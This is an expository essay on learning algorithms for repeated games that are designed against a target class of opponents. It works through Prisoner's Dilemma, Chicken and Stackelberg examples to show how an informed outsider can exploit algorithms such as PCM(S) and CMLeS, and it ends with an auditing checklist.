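# Exploitability of learning algorithms designed for a target class of opponents

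## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves open

Some learning algorithms for repeated games come with a guarantee that depends on the opponent. The designer names a set of opponent strategies, called the target class. The algorithm earns nearly as much as any strategy could against a member of that class, and at least a fixed minimum against any other opponent. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) proposed a guarantee of this kind, and *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) gave it a general form. An opponent that knows the algorithm's design can use that knowledge to plan its own play. Powers, Shoham and Vu discussed only briefly how much this reduces the user's payoff, if at all.

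### Repeated games and three examples

In a repeated game, the players play the same small game, called the stage game, round after round. Each round they choose actions simultaneously, see what the others chose and collect a payoff. Powers and colleagues assume that every player knows the payoffs from the start and wants the highest average payoff over all rounds. The players do not know each other's strategies. A strategy is a rule that maps every possible history of play to a probability distribution over the next action. "Always defect" and any learning algorithm are both strategies. A stationary strategy uses the same distribution whatever the history.

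Write Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for player i's expected average payoff when it plays πᵢ and the others play π₋ᵢ. A best response to π₋ᵢ is any πᵢ that makes this number as large as possible, and finding one requires knowledge of π₋ᵢ. A player without that knowledge can still count on its security value:

SVᵢ = max over πᵢ of [ min over π₋ᵢ of Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

This is the highest average that player i can guarantee whatever the others do, and a strategy that achieves it is a maxmin strategy. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome pays every player at least as much and some player strictly more.

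Three games carry most of the argument. In each table the row player's payoff comes first. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting guarantees 1, and nothing guarantees more, so both security values are 1. (Powers and Shoham use 4 where this table has 5, which alters some arithmetic below but no conclusion.)

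Chicken, with the payoffs of DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*:

| | Action 1 (yield) | Action 2 (dare) |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1 (yield)** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Action 2 (dare)** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Each player wants to dare while the other yields, but both get nothing if both dare. A player who yields always gets at least 0.25, which is each player's security value.

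The Stackelberg game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player a higher payoff than Up whatever the column player does, and never less than 2, so the row player's security value is 2. Neither Left nor Right alone guarantees the column player more than 0. Playing Left with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3 gives the column player an expected payoff of 2/3 against either row, which is its security value.

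Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) use this game in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* to argue that learning and teaching are inseparable when several players adapt. If Row keeps playing Down, an attentive Column learns to answer with Left, and Row gets 2. If Row keeps playing Up, which looks like a mistake in any single round, Column learns to answer with Right, and Row gets 3. Row is then a leader, a player that commits to a strategy to shape the other's response, and Column is a follower, a player that learns a best response.

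### Why no algorithm is best against everyone

No algorithm can play a best response to every opponent. A pair of opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, used by Powers and colleagues, is enough to show why. One plays grim trigger, cooperating until the learner defects once and then defecting forever. The other plays what might be called reverse grim trigger, cooperating until the learner *cooperates* once and then defecting forever.

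The best response to grim trigger is to cooperate throughout, for an average of 3, while the best response to reverse grim trigger is to defect throughout, for an average of 5. The learner has to make its opening move before it has seen anything, so better inference would not help it choose, and a wrong opening leaves it with 1 per round for good. If it opens with cooperation with probability p and plays perfectly from then on, it averages 1 + 2p against grim trigger and 5 − 4p against reverse grim trigger. No value of p reaches both 3 and 5. Setting p = 1/3 minimizes the larger of the two shortfalls, but still leaves the learner 4/3 short against either opponent.

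Opponents that never forgive are a bit peculiar, but the problem remains without them. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) considers only "open-ended" partners. If a learner facing such a partner settles on one fixed action at any point, its long-run average payoff from then on does not depend on what it did before. The game is an N-by-N coordination game that pays 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The proof splits learners by whether they eventually stop exploring.

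Take a learner that does settle down. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, and afterwards matches only the one action that the learner was least likely to settle on. The learner has probably settled on something else, and it collects 1/N per round when 1 was available. Now take a learner that never stops exploring. A partner that knows the algorithm can work out a horizon by which the learner will very probably have switched actions. It plays at random up to that horizon and would start to match only afterwards. The learner nearly always leaves too early to find out. For an arbitrary algorithm, which might settle or might not, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two partners and show that some open-ended partner holds the learner below its best fixed action by at least

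½ · [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

for N of at least 3 and any δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N. In large games this approaches one half of the whole payoff range. There is a caveat. When an algorithm decides at random whether ever to settle, no computer program may be able to carry out the partner's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. For learners that always keep exploring, the partner can do the computation.

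Another option is to ask for less than a best response. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight, and this can be achieved against any opponent. But the comparison assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Against Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's last move, the only way to have no regret is to defect every time, which earns 1, while steady cooperation earns 3. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regret measure that counts the opponent's reactions. Minimising it is a non-convex problem, and the paper's three algorithms all need some restriction or approximation. One relies on an optimisation oracle, one minimises a linear approximation, and one needs opponents that change their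 strategies slowly.

### The criteria

Powers and colleagues require a best response only against a named target class, and they apply the algorithm's guarantees only after an experimentation period, the opening rounds in which it identifies its opponent. This delay lets the guarantees hold against grim trigger. If the learner has already provoked it, the benchmark becomes the best response to an opponent that will defect forever, which earns 1 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The user then permanently loses 2 per round, even though the algorithm has met its guarantees.

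For two players, the criterion has three parts. After the experimentation period, each must hold for any error ε > 0 with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ > 0.

- *Targeted optimality*: if the opponent's strategy belongs to the target class, the average payoff is at least V_BR − ε, where V_BR is the expected average payoff of a best response to that actual opponent.
- *Auto-compatibility*: if both players run the algorithm, their average payoffs are Pareto efficient over the outcomes of the game.
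- *Safety*: against any opponent at all, the average payoff is at least SV − ε.

With more players, a single game can contain copies of the algorithm, members of the target class and outsiders who are neither. The general criterion, guarded optimality, covers every such mixture. Let X be the players who run the algorithm, Y the players who use strategies from the target class, and Z everyone else. After an opening history H, a list of payoffs for the players in X is enforceable if it meets two conditions. First, it gives each of them at least its security value, calculated on the assumption that the players in Y keep to their strategies. Second, the players in X have strategies that earn them at least those payoffs in expectation, whatever Z does. The algorithm is guardedly optimal if, for every ε and δ and every game, there is some number of rounds t after which, with probability at least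 1 − δ, no enforceable list with ε subtracted from each entry is at least as good for everyone in X as the algorithm's payoffs and strictly better for someone. This must be true for every division of the players into X, Y and Z, every choice of target strategies in Y, every behaviour of Z and every opening history of length t.

The assumptions are somewhat pessimistic, because players in Z may coordinate their random choices while players in X must randomise independently. In a two-player game, the definition reduces to the three conditions in the list.

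The criterion reached this form in three steps. Powers and Shoham's 2004 criteria already included targeted optimality and safety, but their self-play condition was weaker. It required only that the algorithm earn as much as it would in the worst Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium dominates. (In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.) If this means an equilibrium of the stage game, two copies that defect on each other forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet the 2004 condition, though they fail the 2007 one. The 2004 algorithm also targeted only stationary opponents. A year later, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham kept the criteria and widened the target class to opponents whose next move depends on the last k rounds, such as Tit-for-Tat. The 2007 article added the stronger self-play condition and extended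 the criterion to n players.

The wider class of opponents requires a longer experimentation period. The 2004 criterion required this period to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the payoff range, while the 2007 definition requires only that it be finite. Powers and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for stationary opponents, but against opponents with memory k the period grows exponentially in k, because an opponent might reward the learner after only one of the exponentially many possible histories. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most τ in total over τ rounds of experimentation. Averaged over a further 2τ/ε rounds, that loss is at most ε/2 per round. The guarantee is therefore of little use in games too short for this averaging.

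Widening the target class still leaves some opponents outside it. Fictitious play, for example, plays a best response to the frequencies of the other player's past actions. It uses the whole history, so it falls outside every class with a fixed memory limit. It is hard to define a target class that includes the other players' own learning algorithms, which Loftin and Oliehoek regard as a major limitation of target classes in general. A learner built for a target class is likely to face opponents outside it often, including some that are not designed to exploit it.

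### The objection and the reply

Powers and colleagues acknowledge that designing an algorithm for a target class of opponents may leave it open to exploitation by algorithms outside that class. They concede that someone who knew the details of their algorithm could write an opponent that does well against it, but they call this "not necessarily disadvantageous". In many games where cooperation is possible, the exposure could encourage the other algorithm to coordinate on a desirable joint outcome. In more adversarial games, the security value still limits how much an opponent can exploit the algorithm.

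The reply is a few sentences long, and the only theorem supporting it is the safety guarantee. The article's tournaments do not test it either, because Powers and colleagues drew the opponents from the existing literature and from random strategies, and designed none of them with knowledge of the new algorithms.

Each half of the reply can be illustrated with a game. In the Stackelberg game, a Row player who knows that Column learns best responses will play Up. Column then earns 2 instead of the 1 it would earn if Row stuck to Down, so Row's knowledge of the design makes both players better off. Any two-player zero-sum game illustrates the adversarial half, because each player's gain is the other's loss. The two security values add up to zero, and an opponent cannot push a safe learner's long-run average payoff more than ε below the learner's security value.

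Chicken is a harder case. Suppose Row's algorithm learns best responses, and Column knows this and dares in every round. Row's best response is to yield, so Row ends up with 0.25 and Column with 1. The players could have cooperated by alternating between the two outcomes in which one dares and the other yields. In a sense they did coordinate, since the outcome is Pareto efficient, but it is a "desirable joint outcome" mainly for Column. Guaranteeing Row its security value doesn't help, because Row already gets that much.

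If the target class contains the stationary strategies, it includes this Column player, because "always dare" is a stationary strategy. Row's algorithm therefore satisfies targeted optimality and safety even as it yields. Powers and colleagues state the objection for algorithms outside the class, but it applies at least as strongly to a player who enters the class on purpose. Powers and Shoham had already seen something like this in their 2004 tournament, where their algorithm always gave way to a committed leader in games like Chicken. Directly after the 2007 reply, Powers and colleagues use Chicken, the awkward case for that reply, to show that two safe algorithms can never form a learning equilibrium (a pair of learning algorithms such that neither user gains by switching to another). Their reason is that a player who knows the other must protect its security value does best to dare every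 time.

### Three meanings of "exploited"

Did Column exploit Row? The answer depends on the benchmark, and at least three are in use.

The most lenient measure of exploitation compares the learner's payoff with its security value. Row earns 0.25, which equals its security value, so by this measure it was not exploited. Safety rules out this kind of exploitation by any opponent, apart from the error ε and the learner's losses while experimenting.

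A stricter measure uses a fair value, a benchmark above the security value. DiGiovanni and Tewari take the egalitarian bargaining solution. Consider every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising jointly over outcomes and that gives each at least its security value. The egalitarian solution is the pair (u₁, u₂) that maximises the smaller of the two gains, u₁ − SV₁ and u₂ − SV₂. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* proposed the same solution for self-play in 2019, in part because it never leaves a player below its maxmin value; *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) also gives an algorithm that learns it when payoffs are noisy. In Chicken the solution is to alternate, or to toss a fair coin for who dares, which pays 0.625 each. The same calculation for the other two games gives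 these values:

| Game and player | Security value | Egalitarian value |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, either player | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken, either player | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Stackelberg game, Row | 2 | 28/9 ≈ 3.11 |
| Stackelberg game, Column | 2/3 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 |

By this measure Column did exploit Row, who received less than half of the fair value. A safe algorithm may still do badly within the gap between the two columns of numbers, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is two thirds of the fair payoff.

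DiGiovanni and Tewari define non-exploitability in terms of the opponent's incentives. They consider opponents with bounded memory that hold the learner below its fair value even when it responds optimally, and that would earn more than their own egalitarian share if the learner played its maxmin strategy. An algorithm is non-exploitable if, for every such opponent, the cumulative shortfall from any per-round payoff above its egalitarian share grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent can still hurt the learner, but it cannot average more than its egalitarian share in the long run by doing so. When the fair value is 0.625, "always dare" counts as exploitative under this definition, but a Column player that copies Row's last action does not, because Row can average 0.625 against it by alternating.

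The fair value depends on the choice of bargaining solution, except in two-player zero-sum games. In those games, the only payoffs that give both players at least their security values are the security values themselves, so the fair value and the security value coincide. This is why the adversarial half of the 2007 reply looks strong for zero-sum games.

The remaining measure is how much the algorithm loses because its opponent knows its design. It compares the algorithm's payoff against an informed outsider, who knows the design and chooses its play accordingly, with its payoff against the same opponent without that knowledge. This measure is the closest to the original objection, but it is the hardest to determine because it requires an assumption about what the uninformed opponent would have done. If Column would otherwise have alternated, its knowledge reduced Row's payoff by 0.375 per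 round. If Column would have yielded to a daring Row, the loss was 0.75. If Column is stubborn and would have dared anyway, the loss was zero, although Row still ended up far below the fair value. The loss can also be negative, as it was for Column in the Stackelberg game, who gained 1 per round because Row knew how it learned.

This measure differs most from the other two in zero-sum games. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to randomise evenly, which earns 0 on average against anyone. But Shoham and colleagues point out that equilibrium players never win the international tournaments, and the 2005 champion credited his success to reading his competitors' minds. A learning algorithm with a well-chosen target class could also earn more than 0 against a predictable opponent. Once that opponent knows the design, it can randomise evenly and bring the learner's average down to 0.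 The security value and the fair value are also 0, so comparing the learner's average with either one shows no loss.

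## Reading the algorithm as an outsider would

Powers and colleagues published pseudocode and proofs for PCM(S) (Partition, Coordinate and Monitor), their algorithm for stationary opponents, so an informed outsider can plan against it line by line. The algorithm sorts the other players into types and treats each type differently. An outsider can therefore choose how it is treated by how it behaves during the sorting. The proofs cover some of the moves this allows. For the others, the only evidence is the printed pseudocode, which may omit checks that were in the program Powers and colleagues ran.

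### The signal and the test

PCM(S) begins by playing one action for τ₁ rounds and then a different action for another τ₁ rounds. Copies of the algorithm use this sequence to recognize each other. A stationary player with |A| actions could produce the same sequence by chance, but the probability of that shrinks like (1/|A|)^τ₁.

The learner then tests every other player by comparing how often the player used each action over the last τ₁ rounds with how often it did so over the whole history. If no frequency differs by more than ε₁, the learner labels the player stationary. Another copy of the learner fails this test by a wide margin, because at the end of the signal it has played its second action in all of the last τ₁ rounds but in only half of the whole history.

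Lemma 1 of the article gives the length of the test. With n players who have at most M actions each, the learner labels all stationary players and all copies correctly with probability at least 1 − δ₁ if

τ₁ ≥ (2/ε₁²) · ln(4Mn/δ₁)

For two players with two actions each, ε₁ = 0.1 and δ₁ = 0.05, τ₁ is 200 × ln 320, or about 1,154 rounds. The signal has two phases of that length, so the learner plays 2,308 rounds before it acts on anything it has observed. Increasing precision by reducing ε₁ to 0.01 raises τ₁ to about 115,400 rounds, while increasing confidence by reducing δ₁ to 0.005 adds only 461.

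The lemma covers only stationary players and copies, so it does not bound the chance that another kind of player passes for one of them.

An outsider can use the signal to confirm which algorithm it faces, since hardly anything else would play one action 1,154 times and then another 1,154 times. It can also profit from the learner's predictability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner has to cooperate for one of the two phases, and an outsider that always defects collects 5 per round in that phase while the learner collects 0. The main theorem allows for this loss by averaging it over a much longer game.

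The same outsider can still become a partner afterwards. The pseudocode labels any player that fails the stationarity test as cooperating, at least provisionally, whether or not the player ever gave the signal. Suppose the outsider defects for all 2,308 rounds and then cooperates. After 213 rounds of cooperation, its recent frequencies differ from its overall frequencies by more than 0.1, and the learner starts to coordinate with it. The outsider loses 1 point in each of those 213 rounds, but it gained 4 points in each of 1,154 rounds by defecting against the signal. Powers and colleagues intend the label to cover other players too, since they write that a cooperating player only has to follow the protocol and need not run PCM(S). They do not discuss a player that exploits the signal before cooperating.

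### The best-response module

If every other player appears stationary, PCM(S) plays a best response to the observed frequencies. The simplest way for an opponent to exploit this is to commit to a stationary strategy whose best response favors the opponent, like the Column player who always dares in Chicken.

An outsider that poses as a member of the class can be much worse for the learner. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the two match and loses 1 if they don't. The learner's security value is 0, which it can guarantee by tossing a coin. Suppose the outsider alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails in the first round.

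After 2,308 rounds, the outsider has shown each side 1,154 times, so the learner's two actions look equally good. Suppose the learner breaks ties by playing heads. The outsider shows tails. Tails is now ahead by one, so the learner plays tails, and the outsider shows heads. The counts are level again, so the cycle repeats and the learner loses every round. The test never triggers, because alternation keeps both frequencies at about one half in any window. If the learner breaks ties at random, it still loses half a point per round on average.

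This assumes that the learner updates its best response every round, which the pseudocode seems to imply but does not state. A learner that settles permanently on heads would break even against alternation, but the outsider could then drift towards tails without failing the test, because the test compares recent play with a history that the drift is also changing. If the recent frequency of tails stays just under ε₁ above the overall frequency, the overall frequency rises by about ε₁ · ln(t/t₀) as the history grows from t₀ to t rounds. With ε₁ = 0.1, it rises from one half to nearly one by the time the history is about 148 times its original length.

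In either version the learner ends up far below its security value, which the safety guarantee should rule out. The printed loop for this module doesn't check the learner's payoff, and neither lemma makes up for the missing check. Lemma 1 does not cover impostors, and Lemma 2 covers the coordination module, which the learner never reaches in a two-player game while the outsider passes as stationary. The check may only have been left out in printing, since it would take just one line telling the learner to play the maxmin strategy if its average payoff falls below the security value. MetaStrategy, which Powers and Shoham published in 2004, has such a line.

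### Coordination and monitoring

Once the learner has at least one partner, it looks for a joint plan that maximises the sum of the partners' payoffs while guaranteeing each partner at least its security value, whatever the non-partners do. In practice the plan is a repeating cycle of mixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the plan is mutual cooperation, and in the Stackelberg game it is Up and Right.

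Chicken has many such plans, because every mixture of the two outcomes in which exactly one player dares has the same total, 1.25. The players therefore need a way to agree on one. Each starts with its own plan and reconsiders in every round with a small probability γ. A player that reconsiders joins another group of partners if that group is at least as large as its own. The designer sets γ low enough that two players rarely reconsider at about the same time.

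An outsider in Chicken can dare every round and never reconsider. When the learner eventually reconsiders, it takes the outsider's play as given, finds that yielding brings the total payoff to 1.25, and yields, which gets it 0.25 per round. Other players can't detect that the outsider is breaking the rules, because they can't see the random draws that determine when a player reconsiders.

Lemma 2 covers impostors during coordination. According to its proof, the payoff constraints still hold if the impostors conform to the process. They hold here, since the outcome is efficient and the learner gets its security value. The proof does not cover who chose among the efficient outcomes, so the advantage of being stubborn is an inference from the procedure.

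The learner then monitors the plan, and if any partner's average payoff falls more than ε below what the plan should give, it searches for the player responsible. It checks larger and larger sets of players, calculating what everyone would have earned if the players in each set had kept to their expected frequencies. Lemma 2 shows that, with high probability, this search finds at least one impostor and misidentifies no honest partner or stationary player as one. The proof also covers impostors that change their play late, and groups of impostors that correlate their moves while each one's frequencies look right. In games with three or more players, it also covers impostors that pass as stationary, since the search includes them.

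The outsider can still exploit the tolerance, ε. The proofs scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.1 is half a point in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperating learner loses 3 points each time the outsider defects. The outsider can therefore defect in just under one round in six throughout the game, averaging about 3.33 points per round while the learner averages about 2.5. It can also save its defections for later, because the proof treats the monitored payoff as a running average since the plan began. After 5,000 rounds of cooperation, it can defect almost 1,000 times in a row before the average has fallen by half a point, which is useful if it knows when the game will end. This doesn't violate the theorem, which guarantees payoffs only to within ε.

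### The fallback

When the learner has no partners left, it plays its maxmin strategy. The printed loop has no exit, so it does this for the rest of the game. An outsider can bring this about on purpose by openly breaking the plan, and will then face a fixed strategy that it can calculate in advance. Whether that is attractive depends on the game:

| Game and learner | Learner's fallback | Outsider's best payoff against it | Outsider's payoff as a partner |
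|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| Stackelberg game, learner is Row | Down | 1 | 2 |
| Stackelberg game, learner is Column | Left with probability 2/3 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | 3 |
| Chicken | Yield | 1 | 0.25 to 1 |

Powers and colleagues designed the fallback only as protection, but it works as a punishment in the first three rows and as a reward in Chicken. In Chicken, an outsider can get itself expelled and then dare forever, without relying on the learner to join its plan.

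The fallback is also easy to replace. Powers and colleagues tried GIGA, a no-regret learner, instead of the maxmin strategy and saw moderate gains. But GIGA keeps adapting, so an outsider that triggers it can again lead the player.

### Opponents with memory

PCM(A) targets opponents with a memory of k rounds. It has the same control flow as PCM(S), but it keeps a set of frequencies for each possible history of length k rather than one set per opponent. To decide whether an opponent belongs to the class, it compares the frequencies after the same history at different times. Its best-response module, MemBR, computes the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's observed reactions.

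In matching pennies, PCM(A) would learn to predict the alternating player and win every time, because alternation depends only on the player's own last move and so has a memory of one round. But a similar attack with a longer memory would probably work. The outsider keeps a separate tally for each history of length k, predicts the learner's choice, and shows the other side. Its reactions after any one of these histories then look random, although its rule depends on more than k rounds. Whether the attack fully succeeds depends on how the learner plans ahead, which the published description doesn't specify.

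An outsider can also keep some histories from occurring, so that the learner cannot learn what follows them. The proof outline for PCM(A) addresses this. The learner assumes the most favourable reactions consistent with what it has seen. To make a plan do worse than predicted, the outsider has to let one of the hidden histories occur, and once the learner has seen that history often enough, it makes a new plan. This can happen at most once per history, so the outsider can mislead the learner for only a limited number of plans. With two players, two actions and k = 3, the limit is 64.

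TPCM(A), a version for two players, adds an initial teaching phase in which the learner plays a randomised form of Godfather. This strategy offers the opponent more than its security value for playing a particular action and punishes it for refusing. If the opponent later turns out to be neither a class member nor a partner, the learner defaults to Godfather when its payoff during teaching came close to the target, and to MemBR otherwise. In both cases, it switches to the maxmin strategy if its average payoff drops below its security value.

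The opponent therefore decides whether it will face a teacher or a follower. In Chicken, an outsider that keeps daring through the teaching phase loses some payoff at first, but then faces a learner that seeks best responses and yields. The security check does not react to yielding. Patience matters in such contests, and Powers and Shoham attribute part of plain Godfather's advantage over their own algorithm in games like Prisoner's Dilemma to Godfather's waiting longer for the opponent to adapt.

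Their own algorithm was Manipulator, the 2005 predecessor of TPCM(A). It also opens with a randomised Godfather. Its design prevents the opponent from gaining by the obvious trick of deviating for one round and returning to the target action in the next, even though the punishment lasts only one round.

Manipulator takes its control flow from MetaStrategy, which classifies its opponent only once. At the end of the opening, MetaStrategy compares the opponent's play in the first τ₁ rounds with its play in the last τ₁. If the two are similar, it commits to a best response to the history so far. After that it monitors only its own average payoff, so an outsider can change strategy at that point and use up any surplus the learner has accumulated.

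Suppose the learner is Column in the Stackelberg game. Row plays Up during the opening, and Column settles on Right. Row plays Up for T more rounds, and Column gets 2 in each. Row then switches to Down, which gives Column 0 and Row 4. It takes about 2T rounds of Down for Column's average since the opening to fall to its security value of 2/3. By then Row has averaged about 3.67, compared with 3 for always playing Up. The safety guarantee has held throughout, but a check over a shorter window would have been triggered much earlier.

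### Classes defined only by a memory bound

Chakraborty and Stone's *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* introduces CMLeS (Convergence with Model Learning and Safety). The algorithm's target class is every opponent with a memory of at most K_max rounds, except those that make it impossible to recover from early exploration, such as grim trigger. The class also includes opponents that behave arbitrarily at first and later settle into a bounded memory.

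The algorithm first checks whether it is playing against copies of itself. All copies compute the same Nash equilibrium of the stage game and play it for a while. If any player's action frequencies are too far from this equilibrium, the algorithm runs a probe. The first time, it repeats one action K_max + 1 times. The second time, it repeats the action K_max times and then plays a different one. A deterministic opponent with a memory of K_max rounds sees the same recent history before the last move of both probes, so it cannot match both last moves. Later probes repeat the first, and an opponent that randomises eventually fails to match one. When an opponent fails to match a probe, the algorithm switches to its best-response module, MLeS.

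An outsider with a longer memory can count the probes and pass them all. If it also deviates during the equilibrium phases, the learner alternates between equilibrium play and probes and never reaches the best-response module. Chakraborty and Stone handle this case with a payoff check before each new equilibrium phase. The learner compares its average payoff with its security value, and if the average is more than ε lower, it plays the maxmin strategy long enough to make up the difference. The outsider can still keep the learner from playing a best response, but it can't hold the learner's average below the security value in the long run.

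They also concede that CMLeS cannot tell a copy of itself from an opponent that plays the computed equilibrium from the start, and they exclude such opponents from their theorem. In Chicken, an outsider can therefore play the computed equilibrium if it is the one in which the outsider dares and the learner yields. If it is a different equilibrium, the outsider can fail the probe and lead the best-response module instead.

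To estimate the length of the opponent's memory, MLeS builds a model for every length from 0 to K_max and chooses the shortest one that longer models do not improve on. Success depends on ψ, which measures how far the predictions of a model that is one round too short must be from the opponent's actual behavior. The learner has to see every relevant history (8/ψ²) · ln(4/ρ) times, where ρ is a small error probability. Chakraborty and Stone give the example of an opponent that plays some action with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7 depending on the last round, for which ψ is 0.25. With ρ = 0.01, that requires about 770 visits to each history. An outsider that depends less on the oldest round, so that ψ is 0.05, raises this to about 19,200. The theorem allows for the delay, since its bound grows with 1/ψ, but the delay still hurts a user in a short game.

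CMLeS also shows that omitting a payoff check is a realistic mistake. In a note on the corrected version, Chakraborty and Stone report that the version in the proceedings could settle on a short-memory model of an arbitrary opponent and earn less than its security value. They found the flaw after discussions with peers and added the check described above. The best-response loop of PCM(S), as printed, has the same weakness.

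*Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) presents an earlier algorithm, LoE-AIM, whose pseudocode has no security fallback. The learner assumes that after any unfamiliar history the opponent will do whatever gives the learner the highest payoff, which draws the learner towards histories it has not seen. An extended version stores models of past opponents. It observes a new opponent for 20 rounds, looks for the closest stored model, and uses it as a starting point for the next 80. An outsider could imitate a familiar opponent for 20 rounds and then change. The learner compares its conclusions again only after the 80 rounds are over, and only to decide whether to store the new model.

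### What a wider class buys and costs

A wider target class leaves fewer opponents outside it. Tit-for-Tat is outside the target class of PCM(S) but inside that of PCM(A). The target class of CMLeS includes every bounded-memory opponent for which recovery from exploration is possible, and the designer doesn't have to list them.

The obvious cost is the exponential growth in exploration. With two players and two actions there are 4ᵏ possible histories of length k to visit. The proof outline for PCM(A) requires at least

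(8n²M^(2nk+2)/ε²) · ln(2M^(nk+1)/δ₁)

observations. For ε = 0.1 and δ₁ = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Memory k | Histories | Observations in the proof outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 million |
| 2 | 16 | 23 million |
| 3 | 64 | 448 million |

The learner may also have trouble reaching a history that includes the opponent's moves. Let λ be the smallest positive probability that the opponent gives to any action. In the worst case, reaching a history takes time proportional to (1/λ) raised to the power of the number of histories. With λ = 0.1 and k = 1, this factor is already 10,000. It disappears if the opponent reacts only to the learner's moves, and Powers and colleagues call the assumptions behind these bounds extremely pessimistic. But an outsider that can slow exploration also delays the guarantees.

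CMLeS reduces this exploration by visiting only histories as long as the opponent's true memory, K. In one of Chakraborty and Stone's three-player experiments, K was 5 and K_max was 10, so there were 32,768 histories to explore instead of more than a billion. The sample bound in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) is proportional to the number of length-K histories and, apart from a logarithm, grows only with the cube of K_max. Storage still grows exponentially in K_max, because the learner keeps a model for every length. Chakraborty and Stone advise designers who have no idea how much opponents remember to choose the largest K_max the computer can handle. An outsider that can estimate the learner's computing resources can then guess how long its own memory must be to stay outside the target class.

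A less obvious cost is that a wider class contains more leaders. Every strategy in the class is one that the learner has promised to answer with a best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody can lead a learner that targets only stationary opponents, because defecting is the best response to all of them. A learner that targets opponents with a memory of one round is easier to lead. Let the outsider defect whenever the learner defected in the previous round, and cooperate with probability q whenever the learner cooperated. The learner's options are:

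- cooperate every time, for 3q per round
- defect every time, for 1 per round
- alternate, for (1 + 4q)/2 per round

The learner's best response is to cooperate every time if q is above 1/2. At q = 0.51 it earns 1.53 per round, about half of what it would earn from mutual cooperation, while the outsider earns 3.98. The learner has still met both guarantees, because it earns more than its security value of 1 and plays a best response. It also earns more than the 1 per round from mutual defection, so the wider class has not made it worse off than a learner that always defects, but has given the outsider a way to take most of the gain.

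According to Chakraborty and Stone's variant of the No Free Lunch theorem, an algorithm that tries to fully exploit one class of strategies can itself be exploited by another. Widening the target class changes which strategies can exploit the algorithm and how much memory they need.

### A checklist for auditing an algorithm

An auditor needs the pseudocode, the statement of each theorem and the payoffs of the games in which the user will play.

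1. Write down exactly what the sorting test measures. If it measures frequencies, an outsider is free to vary the order of its moves and to react to the learner.
2. Find out when the test runs and which rounds it compares. Look for a point after which a switch goes unnoticed, and for a baseline that an outsider can shift gradually.
3. Check which errors the test's error bound covers. A low chance of misjudging a true class member says nothing about impostors.
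4. For each label that the learner can assign, work out the cheapest behaviour that earns it and what treatment follows.
5. Calculate what an opponent can gain by committing to a strategy inside the target class. Repeat this whenever the class changes.
6. Trace every loop and confirm that it compares the learner's payoff with the security value. Note whether the comparison uses a running average, which lets an outsider spend an earlier surplus.
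7. If several efficient outcomes are possible, find the rule that selects one, and see what happens when one player refuses to move.
8. Multiply the monitoring tolerance by the expected number of rounds. This is roughly what a careful outsider can take without detection.
9. Calculate the opponent's best reply to the fallback and compare it with the payoff from cooperating. If the fallback pays the opponent more, expect it to trigger the fallback. Check whether the learner can ever leave it.
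10. Add up the most that the learner can lose during the experimentation period, and compare the length of that period with the length of the game.
11. For each opening found, look for the theorem that covers it and read which opponents the theorem excludes. Build an opponent for every opening that no theorem covers, and run it.

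## Measuring how much an informed outsider can gain

An opponent who exploits a weakness in an algorithm's pseudocode may gain a great deal or almost nothing. Most of the theorems that quantify this gain concern no-regret learners. Their designers did not name a target class, but the no-regret guarantee implies one. Against a stationary opponent, the best fixed action in hindsight is a best response, so a no-regret learner satisfies targeted optimality for the class of stationary strategies. It is also safe, because some fixed action earns at least the security value against whatever action frequencies the opponent used, and the learner does nearly as well as that action.

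An opponent that plans ahead and changes its play during the game is an outsider to this class. The learner's guarantee still holds against it but does not directly limit what the outsider earns.

### Early exploiters

A policy hill-climbing (PHC) learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and each round it moves its mixed strategy a small step towards the action with the highest estimate. *Playing is believing* (Chang and Kaelbling, 2001) introduced PHC-Exploiter, an algorithm designed to play against such learners. It uses the PHC update rule to infer the learner's current mixed strategy from past play and to anticipate the next shift. In matching pennies, where equilibrium play earns 0 on average, PHC-Exploiter earned a positive average payoff.

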